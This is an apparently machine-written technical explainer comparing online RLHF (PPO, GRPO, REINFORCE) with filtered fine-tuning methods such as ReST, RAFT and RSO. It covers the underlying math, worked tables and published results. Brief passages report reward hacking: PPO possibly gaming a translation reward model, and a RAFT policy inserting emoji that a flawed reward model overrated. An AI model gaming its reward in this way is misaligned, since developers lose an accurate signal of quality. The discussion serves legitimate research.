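# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Versus Offline Policy Improvement with a Reward Model

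## How a reward model is learned and the two ways to train on it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about its answers. People compare answers and pick the better one, a second neural network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that get high scores from that network. The method became famous with ChatGPT, whose training followed that of an earlier OpenAI model, InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times its size.

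Developers can use a trained reward model in two broad ways. Online reinforcement learning repeatedly samples answers from the current language model, scores them, and updates the model after each batch. Filtered fine-tuning samples a batch of answers, keeps only the high-scoring ones, and trains the model on them as if a person had written them. Filtered fine-tuning is much simpler to run, but researchers disagree about how much worse it performs. Developers don't always choose a single method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes recipes that use several in sequence.

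### The policy and its starting point

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible answer y, written π(y|x). This is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the text before it. In most reinforcement learning problems, an action changes the situation, and another action follows. Lambert explains that standard RLHF is simpler because the prompt comes from a dataset and the whole answer counts as one action, which receives a single score.

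Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given example answers. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote the examples, and the training set had about 13,000 prompts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes weaknesses of SFT. SFT doesn't distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless choice between synonyms. It also pushes the model towards every example, including the bad ones. Examples are also expensive to collect, because writing a good answer is often harder than comparing two.

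### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A *preference pair* is a prompt with two answers and a record of which one a person liked better. Lambert's *Lecture 2* gives an example where the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The first answer explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The second mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff". The labeler picks the first.

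A pair like this shows which answer won but not by how much. To get scores out of many such pairs, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden strength p, and supposes that a judge picks answer i over answer j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Strengths have to be positive, while a neural network can output any number, so the usual step is to write p = exp(r) and call r the reward. The formula then becomes:

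P(i preferred to j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

The predicted chance that one answer is preferred over another depends only on the gap between their rewards. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95% for the higher-scoring answer. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change these chances, so a reward of 4 means little without the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that example answers written by the labelers averaged 0.

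Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It scores all answers to a prompt on a single scale. If A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than C, the formula always predicts that people will prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if their actual choices differ.

The *reward model* is the network that learns these scores. It is usually a copy of the SFT model, with the next-token prediction layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. For each preference pair, training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeler's choice. The loss is 0.31 when the model ranks a pair correctly with a score gap of 1, and 1.31 when it ranks the pair incorrectly with the same gap, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

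Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept all the pairs from each prompt together in one training step.

In the InstructGPT project, reward models matched the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward models therefore predicted a labeler's choices about as well as a second labeler would have, but still disagreed with the labeler on more than a quarter of comparisons.

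A reward model also learns the labelers' habits. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained models to summarize and got what they called "smart copiers", which mostly copied whole sentences from the source. One explanation they offered is that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

### The objective: reward minus distance

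The obvious thing to do with a reward model is to maximize its score. But the scores are only trustworthy on answers like the ones in the comparison data, and a policy that chases them without limit can end up with high scores and poor answers, a failure known as overoptimization. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, normally the SFT model:

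maximize: expected reward − β × KL(trained policy ‖ starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting policy's. For each answer sampled from the trained policy, we divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the logarithm of the result. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over many answers. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

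This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as:

best policy(y|x) = starting policy(y|x) × exp(reward/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and β is 1.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Best policy |
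|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

The products in the middle column add up to 2.15, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. C has the highest reward, but B ends up the most likely answer because it started out three times as likely as C. Putting all the probability on C would give a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. That is worse than the 0.5 from not training at all, while the best policy gets 0.77.

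An answer's net score is its reward minus β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has grown. The solution has this form because the best policy gives every answer the same net score (0.77 in the example). If one answer had a higher net score than another, shifting a little probability from the lower-scoring answer to the higher-scoring one would raise the total, so the policy would not be the best.

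The result depends heavily on β. At β = 10 the three probabilities barely change, to 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12. At β = 0.5 the probability of answer C rises to 0.66. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, used β = 0.1, which in this example would give C a probability above 99.9%. The effect of β depends on the spread of the rewards, so 0.1 isn't necessarily too low for their experiments. Even with the rewards on a fixed scale, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end at quite different KL divergences from the starting model, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence.

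The model from which the distance is measured also matters. Xiong and colleagues always use the original SFT model. They point out that if each round uses the previous round's policy instead, the small moves add up and the reward ends up dominating anyway.

Although the solution is known, developers train a policy towards it because computing it directly is impractical. The formula includes Z(x), a sum over every possible answer. Ziegler and colleagues worked with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and continuations of 24 tokens, which allows more than 10^112 answers to each prompt. Developers could sample from the best policy without computing Z(x) by drawing answers from the starting policy and accepting each with a probability that depends on its reward. But Xiong and colleagues calculated that this accepts only about 4 in 100,000 draws when a typical answer scores 1 below the best one and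 β is 0.1.

### The two routes

Online reinforcement learning works in a loop. The current policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes answers that scored better than expected more likely and answers that scored worse less likely. The updated policy then generates the next batch. Answers that come from the current policy are called *on-policy data*. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million answers through this loop, in batches of 512 for summarization, so the policy went through nearly 4,000 rounds of sampling and updating. The KL penalty is usually subtracted from each answer's score.

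Filtered fine-tuning separates generating answers from training on them. The policy writes a batch of answers, often several to each prompt. The reward model scores them, and a rule decides which to keep, for instance the best answer to each prompt or every answer above a threshold. The policy is then trained on the kept answers with ordinary SFT. The rejected answers are not used, and the policy generates no new ones during training. Developers can stop there or repeat the process with the improved policy, which is called expert iteration. RAFT and ReST, both from 2023, belong to this family. The basic recipe has no explicit KL term, although *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) shows how to subtract one from the scores before ranking. Filtered fine-tuning has the same broad aim as online reinforcement learning, but it is not guaranteed to reach the exact solution above.

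Preference-only training, which includes DPO (direct preference optimization) and IPO, fits the policy directly to the preference pairs. Unlike both routes, it has no separate reward model and, in its basic form, draws no new answers during training. DPO gets there by running the formula for the best policy backwards:

reward(x, y) = β × log(best policy(y|x) / starting policy(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

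Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. The remaining expression contains only the policy and its starting point, so Rafailov and colleagues could train the policy with the kind of loss normally used to train a reward model.

A *verifier* is a program that scores an answer by checking it directly, for example by comparing a final number with the known result or by running tests on code. Unlike a reward model, it needs no preference data, but it only works on tasks where such a check exists. An older use of the word can mislead. As Lambert explains, the "verifiers" in the 2021 paper that introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, were learned networks, so they belong with reward models.

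### Two meanings of "online"

Researchers use "online" in two senses, and confusing them can reverse the apparent meaning of a result. In the first sense, training is online if the policy keeps producing new answers to learn from. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the word this way, treating original RLHF as online and DPO on fixed samples as offline. In the second sense, training is online if humans keep labelling new answers as it proceeds.

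In an early experiment, Ziegler and colleagues compared online and offline data collection, using PPO to train the policy in both cases. In the online version, they kept collecting labels on the ​changing policy's answers and retrained the reward model 19 times. In the offline version, the reward model learned only from labels on the original model's answers. Labelers preferred the online policy 71% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts, but the two policies tied on continuing a text with positive sentiment. Since both policies were trained with reinforcement learning, the 71% result is evidence about the effect of fresh labels and doesn't show that reinforcement learning beats filtered fine-tuning.

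Stiennon and colleagues said they moved "entirely to the offline setting", though they still used PPO. By "offline" they meant that they sent labelers large batches of comparisons, retrained on all the data gathered so far, and repeated the process. Xiong and colleagues would call that online, because they define offline training as training without further human feedback. By that definition, PPO against a fixed reward model and RAFT are both offline. But in the RAFT paper, which Dong and Xiong also led, Dong and colleagues describe their data as "online generated samples".

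Some recent papers still use the label-based meaning of "offline." *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains with PPO and describes its setting as offline. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) distinguishes offline from online RLHF by whether new feedback is collected on the updated policy's answers. The table treats the two questions separately.

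| Training method | Fresh answers from the current policy? | Fresh human labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Online reinforcement learning, fixed reward model | Yes | No |
| Online reinforcement learning, reward model retrained on new comparisons | Yes | Yes |
| Filtered fine-tuning, one round | Only before training starts | No |
| Expert iteration, fixed reward model | At the start of each round | No |
| Preference-only training on a fixed dataset | No | No |

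From here on, "online" refers to fresh answers from the current policy. Where fresh human labels are meant, the text says so.

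## The case for generating, filtering and fine-tuning

Filtered fine-tuning became a serious alternative to PPO in 2023, when two groups reported that it reached higher rewards with a simpler training process. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues applied it to machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023), and Dong and colleagues applied their version, RAFT, mainly to dialogue.

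Both groups wanted to keep the convenience of SFT without depending on a fixed set of examples. SFT can only teach a model to give excellent answers if the dataset contains some, and Dong and colleagues point out that a fixed dataset rarely covers the answers an ideal policy would give. The model can instead generate as many new answers as needed. Most will be mediocre, but a reward model can be used to select the good ones.

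### ReST: one batch, several passes

ReST starts from an SFT model and alternates between two stages, called Grow and Improve.

In the Grow stage, the current policy generates many answers to every prompt in the training set. For German-to-English translation, Gulcehre and colleagues sampled 100 translations of each German sentence, about 16 million in all, and added the original human translations. They then scored each translation with a reward model called Metric X, using only the German sentence and the proposed English one. They stored the scores, so they had to compute them only once.

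In the Improve stage, the policy trains on the answers that score above a threshold τ. The loss is ordinary SFT loss with a switch in front of it:

loss = average of [1 if score > τ, otherwise 0] × SFT loss

The stage then repeats on the same pool with a higher threshold. The thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and shorter runs skipped the lower ones. Each pass starts from the previous pass's policy and uses a lower learning rate, because fewer answers meet the threshold each time and language models quickly overfit small datasets. After the last pass, the researchers can stop or use the final policy to generate a new pool in a second Grow stage.

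The first threshold has to be above the current policy's average score from the reward model. Every answer that passes then scores above that average, so a policy that learns to reproduce those answers will have a higher average score.

The human translations stay in the training data throughout, as long as they also pass the threshold. Gulcehre and colleagues kept them to stop the policy from drifting too far from human text. The basic version of ReST has no KL penalty, so keeping these translations is its main protection against drift.

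To see how the filter works, suppose the policy has written four translations of an easy sentence, A, and four of a hard sentence, B. The eight scores average 0.685, so a first threshold of 0.7 is just high enough. The last column shows what RAFT would keep.

| Answer | Score | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 | Above 0.9 | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.97 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A2 | 0.92 | yes | yes | yes | |
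| A3 | 0.83 | yes | yes | | |
| A4 | 0.66 | | | | |
| B1 | 0.74 | yes | | | yes |
| B2 | 0.57 | | | | |
| B3 | 0.48 | | | | |
| B4 | 0.31 | | | | |
| Average of kept answers | | 0.865 | 0.907 | 0.945 | 0.855 |

The first pass trains on four answers, the second on three and the third on two. All three passes use A1 and A2, although the policy generated them only once. The average score of the training data rises with each pass, but sentence B drops out after the first, so the later passes train only on the easy sentence.

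This problem is less severe with 100 translations per sentence than in the toy batch, but a single threshold can still leave hard sentences with no training data. Gulcehre and colleagues recognized this and also tried a separate threshold for each sentence, keeping translations above a given percentile of that sentence's scores. The results were similar to those with a single threshold, and the gains flattened beyond the 90th percentile.

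They tried replacing the SFT loss with more elaborate ones from offline reinforcement learning, some of which use a second network to estimate the expected reward. The plain SFT loss gave the highest reward scores.

### RAFT: the best answer to each prompt

RAFT filters answers by rank, keeping only the best of K for each prompt in each round. The policy is fine-tuned on these answers and then generates the next round's. Dong and colleagues used 2,048 prompts per round and repeated the process until the reward stopped rising.

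In the toy batch, RAFT keeps A1 and B1, so its training data still covers both sentences, though with a lower average score than any of ReST's three passes. Comparing answers only within a prompt also suits the reward model, because Bradley-Terry scores aren't comparable across prompts. A single threshold for all prompts can therefore select easy prompts instead of good answers.

K controls how selective the filter is. Suppose an answer scores higher than a fraction F of everything the policy might write for a prompt. Ignoring ties, its chance of being selected is its ordinary probability multiplied by K × F^(K−1). For K = 8, this factor is about 0.06 for a median answer, 3.8 for one at the 90th percentile and 8 for the best. In one set of dialogue experiments, raising K from 8 to 16 to 32 increased the final reward from 2.180 to 2.251 to 2.329, a gain of 0.07 or 0.08 points per doubling.

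The same factor relates RAFT to the KL-penalized objective. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) proves that selection rules of this kind sample from the exact solution to that objective with a reshaped reward. For best-of-K with β = 1, the formula above gives a reshaped reward of (K − 1) × log F, which depends only on an answer's rank. If the reward model gives the best answer a much too high score, that answer gains no more than if it had scored just above the second-best.

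Selection also limits how far one round can move the policy. Xiong and colleagues cite a result that the KL divergence between the selected responses and the policy that generated them is at most log K − (K − 1)/K, which is 1.2 for K = 8 and 2.5 for K = 32. They note that PPO runs can end with a KL divergence of more than 25 from their starting point. However, RAFT's small moves can add up over many rounds, and developers who want to limit the total can use its optional KL penalty.

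### Other ways to use the scores

ReST and RAFT throw away most of what the policy writes. Other methods make some use of the weaker answers.

*Reward weighting* trains on all the answers but multiplies each answer's loss by exp(reward/β), so better answers count for more. *Reward conditioning* puts each answer's score in the text before it during training. The model learns what answers with each score look like, and users later ask for a high score.

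*Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) compared both methods with filtering and PPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 rated the answers to 160 prompts from 1 to 10.

| Training method | Average GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|
| Reward conditioning | 7.06 |
| PPO | 7.02 |
| SFT | 6.45 |
| Filtering | 6.05 |
| Reward weighting | 5.62 |

Human reviewers also ranked conditioning and PPO roughly equal at the top and weighting last, but they ranked filtering above SFT. They judged richness, clarity and friendliness, and did not check whether the answers were true.

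The poor result for filtering is weak evidence about ReST or RAFT. Hu and colleagues filtered about 100,000 answers that were already in their SFT and preference datasets, so the policy never trained on its own best answers. They also weighted the answers only mildly by reward. With standardized rewards and β set to 5, an answer two standard deviations above the mean got only 2.2 times the weight of an answer two standard deviations below it. Many poor answers therefore kept substantial weight in training, which probably explains why the model came last.

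Reward conditioning did well here, but Gulcehre and colleagues got no notable improvement from it in translation. It can also produce irrelevant text when the requested score is low. When Hu and colleagues asked their model for an answer scoring −5 to a question about time management, it produced a garbled request for Python code to solve differential equations.

RSO (statistical rejection sampling optimization) aims directly at the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, drew 64 answers per prompt from the SFT model and selected eight of them at random, favouring those with high scores. Each candidate's chance of acceptance is

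exp((score − highest remaining score) / β)

For sentence A in the toy batch, with β = 0.1, the acceptance chances on the first pass are 100%, 61%, 25% and 4.5%. As β approaches zero, only the top answer is accepted, so best-of-n is a limiting case of RSO. Liu and colleagues argue that best-of-n relies too heavily on the reward model. Of the four values they tried (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), β = 0.5 worked best.

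RSO uses the reward model to compare the accepted answers in pairs, then trains the policy on those pairs with a loss like DPO's rather than fine-tuning it on the answers directly. The policy therefore learns from the worse answer in each pair as well as the better one. To compare RSO with other methods, Liu and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model and had a larger language model, PaLM 2-L, judge its answers against reference texts.

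| Training method | Win rate, Reddit summaries | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| ReST, one round, one threshold | 34% | 16% |
| RAFT, one round | 54% | 25% |
| DPO on the original human preference pairs | 68% | 24% |
| DPO loss on scored pairs from the SFT model | 69% | 40% |
| RSO | 72% | 41% |

This is a poor result for simple filtering, although the test left out the features that ReST and RAFT rely on most. It ran ReST without rising thresholds and ran both methods for only one round.

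By PaLM 2-L's judgement, most of RSO's advantage over RAFT seems to come from training on pairs. The last two rows of the table use the same loss and reward model, and differ only in whether rejection sampling chose the answers. Rejection sampling added one to three points, while moving from RAFT to pairs added about 15. Human raters showed a stronger preference for rejection sampling. Shown three summaries at a time, they picked RSO's 48% of the time, DPO's 21%, and those from the model trained on ordinary SFT samples 10%.

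When β is small, rejection sampling rejects almost every draw if candidates are compared with the best possible answer. Liu and colleagues avoid this by comparing candidates only with the best of the 64, but Xiong and colleagues warn that the accepted answers may then poorly approximate the intended distribution. Their alternative, multi-step RSO, starts with a large β and lowers it in stages, each sampling from the policy produced by the previous one. With enough stages, more than a third of draws are accepted at each. In their experiments, a larger reward model standing in for human judgement gave multi-step RSO a reward of 2.59, compared with 2.25 for ordinary RSO and 2.15 for DPO.

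### Why advocates prefer filtering

Advocates first argue that filtering reuses data. Sampling from a large model takes a lot of computation, so ReST uses the samples from one Grow stage for several Improve passes. Because generation and training are separate, the answers can also come from a model other than the one being trained, which Dong and colleagues tried.

Dong and colleagues also argue that training is more stable with RAFT than with PPO. RAFT's updates are ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and it needs only the order of the reward scores. PPO is sensitive to the size of the scores, so they subtracted 4.82 from each one before running PPO, which made the starting policy's average about zero. This subtraction doesn't change which answers RAFT selects.

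Generating, filtering and fine-tuning also has fewer settings to adjust than PPO. RAFT adds the number of prompts per round, the sampling temperature (which controls how varied the answers are), K and the optional KL penalty to the usual SFT settings. Hu and colleagues say that bad choices in PPO can make the policy collapse, and the choices they list include the random seed, KL penalty, learning rate, batch size and various implementation tricks. ReST is less simple to tune than RAFT. Gulcehre and colleagues found that the right number of Improve passes varied between datasets, and that the choice of thresholds greatly affected the final result.

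Generating and filtering answers before fine-tuning lets developers inspect the data before the model trains on it. In an early RAFT experiment, the reward model gave undeservedly high scores to answers containing emoji and the # symbol, and the policy soon began putting them in random places. Dong and colleagues noticed because the variety of the filtered data dropped sharply. They cleaned or deleted the affected answers and carried on with the same reward model. Developers can also monitor the answers in a PPO run, but the basic loop doesn't pause between scoring and updating to let them remove bad ones.

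### ReST against PPO

Gulcehre and colleagues compared ReST with PPO on IWSLT 2014, a standard German-to-English translation dataset. The table shows the average reward, from 0 to 100, on sentences held out from training.

| Training method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.9 |
| Online RL (PPO) | 71.6 |
| ReST, one Grow, no filtering | 71.9 |
| ReST, one Grow, four Improve passes | 77.8 |
| ReST, second Grow, three Improve passes | 83.1 |

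Training on the policy's own unfiltered translations added only one point. Filtering added another 5.9, and the second Grow stage added 5.3. After one Grow stage, the amount of sampling doesn't explain the gap with PPO, because ReST had used 16 million sampled translations and PPO 24 million. ReST used 32 million to reach 83.1 after the second stage.

The researchers also checked BLEU, an older measure that counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. BLEU fell by nearly 8 points under PPO and did not change under ReST. The researchers took the drop as a possible sign of reward hacking, meaning that PPO may have raised the reward model's score without improving the translations. Human raters preferred ReST's translations to those of the SFT model, but their ranking of the ReST versions differed from the reward model's.

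However, the PPO policy gained only 0.7 points of reward while its BLEU score collapsed. A policy that exploits a reward model should gain much more, so this looks at least as much like a training run that went wrong as like exploitation. If the run did go wrong, the comparison shows that ReST beat a weak PPO run, but it is much weaker evidence about online reinforcement learning in general.

The origin of the PPO setup adds to this doubt. Gulcehre and colleagues took it from *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation* (Donato, Yu and colleagues, 2022), which used PPO as a baseline for a new online method, MAD. On the same German-to-English dataset, with BLEU as the reward, PPO raised the score from 30.1 to 31.0 and MAD to 32.1. Averaged over nine translation tasks, PPO gained 0.5 points and MAD 1.9.

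One reason for the difference is that the PPO baseline compared each score with the average of a batch of unrelated sentences, so translations tended to look bad if the sentence was hard and good if it was easy. MAD sampled several translations of each sentence and compared them with one another. GRPO, which later became a standard online method for training models to reason, also compares answers to the same prompt. The method that ReST was compared with in 2023 therefore lacked an improvement that Donato and colleagues had already tested. MAD would have been a fairer test, though nobody has shown that it would have matched ReST on the Metric X reward.

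A further problem is that Gulcehre and colleagues used Metric X to filter the data, to choose which saved version of each policy to keep, and to measure the final result. PPO was also trained to maximize Metric X, so this didn't give ReST an unfair advantage. But the 83.1 measures how well ReST maximized Metric X, and is only indirect evidence of better translation. The experiment was also small by the standards of language models, with a tiny translation network as the policy. The reward model was an established one, for a task with well-developed measures of quality.

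### RAFT against PPO

RAFT's main test was closer to how developers train chatbots. Dong and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on the preferred answers in a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then trained it further with either RAFT or PPO, using the same reward model in both cases, and tested the resulting models on 4,608 new prompts.

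| Model | Reward | Perplexity | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.772 | 3.781 | 145.4 |
| PPO | 2.077 | 4.156 | 127.8 |
| RAFT, K = 32 | 2.294 | 4.031 | 156.2 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, here the answers that people preferred, so lower is better. RAFT got a higher reward than PPO and lost less of the SFT model's ability to predict those answers. Dong and colleagues found that RAFT balanced reward and perplexity better once the reward passed about 1.85, but that PPO could be better for changing the model only slightly.

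Seven people, who weren't told which model had written which answer, and GPT-4 also compared answers to 100 random prompts. Against the PPO model in the table, the people preferred RAFT 66 times and PPO 14 times, with 20 ties. GPT-4 preferred RAFT 65 times and PPO 32 times. These comparisons are important evidence because they don't rely on the score that both models were trained to raise.

The result was less decisive against a second PPO model with half the KL penalty. GPT-4 still favoured RAFT by 69 to 28, but human evaluators preferred it by only 44 to 32. With 100 prompts, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. RAFT's answers were also 22% longer than those of the first PPO model, and some of the preference may have been for length.

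The second PPO model also narrows the gap in reward, scoring about 2.16, though with a worse perplexity of 4.469. RAFT with K = 8, which uses fewer answers per prompt, scored about the same as this model, between 2.143 and 2.198 depending on the sampling temperature. The headline comparison also compared a RAFT model with no KL penalty to a PPO model with a KL coefficient of 0.1. When Dong and colleagues trained RAFT with the same coefficient and K = 8, its reward was 2.029, slightly below PPO's 2.077. RAFT still had better perplexity in all these comparisons.

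PPO's training also put it at a disadvantage. Dong and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried to update the whole model with PPO, so they used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weights and train a small number of added ones. With RAFT, they updated every weight. For PPO, they tried three KL coefficients, two learning rates and two numbers of passes over each batch, and otherwise mostly kept the default settings of a public software package. A team with more memory and time might have got a better result from PPO. Still, RAFT's ability to train the whole model on the available hardware is a practical advantage.

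### What later work has found

Filtered fine-tuning is still in use. *PhysProver* (2026) describes using RAFT to train a model to prove physics theorems, then trying to improve the model with GRPO. GRPO left overall accuracy unchanged at 35.6%, perhaps because it reused the same prompts.

A more controlled test favored GRPO. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) addressed the complaint about uneven tuning by giving filtered fine-tuning the advantage. One round of filtered fine-tuning got a 27-run search for the best settings, while GRPO got a single recipe, largely borrowed from earlier work. Both trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same counting problems, with a verifier in place of a reward model. GRPO was still 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, depending on the set of training prompts. On the set with the largest gap, three rounds of filtered fine-tuning closed about 30%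 of it.

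## The case for online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning has two apparent advantages over filtered fine-tuning: the policy learns from its bad answers as well as its good ones, and those answers include its latest mistakes. Since 2023, researchers have tested in several ways whether these advantages justify the added complexity. Online training usually performed better, but many of the tests compared it with preference-only training rather than with filtered fine-tuning.

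### One PPO update

A PPO update starts with the current policy answering a batch of prompts. The reward model then scores each finished answer. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used batches of 512 answers to train a 7-billion-parameter model.

Next, the training program subtracts the KL penalty at each token. This penalty becomes a bonus if the policy has made the token less likely than it was under the SFT model. At the last token, the program also adds the reward model's score.

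PPO then estimates whether the answer did better than expected, using a second network called the *value network*. This network takes the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the total reward still to come. A token's advantage is the reward that actually followed minus this prediction. PPO can also mix in the value network's later predictions to reduce noise, but Dubois and colleagues chose settings that switch this off. They started the value network as a copy of the reward model, which worked much better than starting from the SFT model.

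Suppose a three-token answer gets a score of 1.0 and β is 0.1.

| Token | Probability, current policy | Probability, SFT model | KL penalty | Reward from here on | Predicted reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.1 | −0.10 |

The first two tokens led to more reward than the value network predicted, so PPO makes them more likely. The third led to slightly less, so PPO makes it less likely, even though the answer as a whole did well. Filtered fine-tuning can't make this distinction, because it raises the probability of every token in the answers it keeps. But the distinction is only useful if the value network predicts well.

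Finally, PPO changes the policy's weights. For each token, it computes the ratio between the token's probability under the policy it is updating and its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. It then maximizes the average of

min(ratio × advantage, clip(ratio) × advantage)

where clip forces the ratio into a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. At the first step the two policies are identical, so the ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. But sampling is slow, so PPO usually takes several steps on the same batch. Dubois and colleagues took four, and by the later steps the policy was no longer quite the one that wrote the answers.

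Clipping stops the policy from moving too far on old data. If a token has an advantage of +1, raising its ratio above 1.2 gains nothing more, so PPO stops pushing it up. If the advantage is −1, PPO stops pushing the token down once the ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping doesn't block corrections when the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, because the formula takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. If a token with an advantage of −1 has become more likely, with a ratio of 1.3, the formula uses −1.3 instead of the clipped −1.2, so PPO keeps pushing it down.

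The training program also adjusts the value network to predict the observed rewards better. It then discards the batch and samples a new one.

### REINFORCE and GRPO: dropping the value network

The value network is another large network to train, and bad predictions from it push tokens in the wrong direction. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, does without it. It treats the whole answer as one action and moves the policy's weights by

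(score − baseline) × gradient of log π(y|x)

The gradient is the direction that makes the answer more likely. The baseline is an estimate of the expected score, such as the average over recent batches. Subtracting it from the score leaves the average update unchanged. Probabilities add up to 1, so pushing every answer up with the same strength has no net effect when averaged over the answers the policy writes.

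The baseline makes the updates much less noisy. Suppose scores range from 4 to 6. Without a baseline, REINFORCE tries to raise the probability of every answer it samples, and the policy improves only because the push is slightly stronger for better answers. With a baseline of 5, it lowers the probability of answers that score below 5. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that REINFORCE works well for RLHF despite its simplicity.

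GRPO gets its baseline by sampling a group of answers to the same prompt:

advantage of an answer = its score − the group's average score

Some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, while PPO can give them different ones.

In the toy translation batch from the previous section, the four translations of the easy sentence average 0.845 and the four of the hard one average 0.525. GRPO would make A1 and A2 (with advantages of 0.125 and 0.075) and B1 and B2 (0.215 and 0.045) more likely, and the other four less likely. A3 has a higher score than any translation of the hard sentence, but GRPO still makes it slightly less likely, because the policy usually does better on the easy sentence. RAFT would train only on A1 and B1. If all the answers in a group get the same score, GRPO learns nothing from that prompt.

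GRPO normally keeps PPO's clipping so that it can reuse a batch. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that the proof justifying this for PPO relies on each token having its own advantage, so it doesn't apply to GRPO. They avoided the problem in their experiments by sampling new answers for every update.

### PPO against filtering in AlpacaFarm

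Dubois and colleagues compared PPO with filtered fine-tuning. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 10,000 example answers, collected human comparisons of its answers to another 10,000 instructions, and trained a reward model on those comparisons. They had another 20,000 instructions, without answers, for training the policies. Crowdworkers then compared each model's answers to 805 test instructions with those of OpenAI's Davinci003. The researchers also ran the whole process with language models in place of the human judges.

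They called their filtering method expert iteration but ran only one round, so the table lists it as filtered fine-tuning. Best-of-1024 draws 1,024 answers from the SFT model for each instruction and returns the one with the highest reward score, without changing the policy.

| Method | Win rate, human feedback | Win rate, simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| Best-of-1024 | 50.7% | 45.0% |
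| Filtered fine-tuning, one round | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| SFT | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| SFT on the preferred answer in each pair | 37.9% | 36.6% |

Each figure has a standard error of just under two percentage points. With human feedback, the improvement from filtering could easily be due to chance, but PPO's 9.4-point lead over filtering is too large to be. Filtering did better with simulated feedback, where it achieved about half of PPO's improvement over SFT. DPO, which Dubois and colleagues tested only in simulation, tied with PPO at 46.8%.

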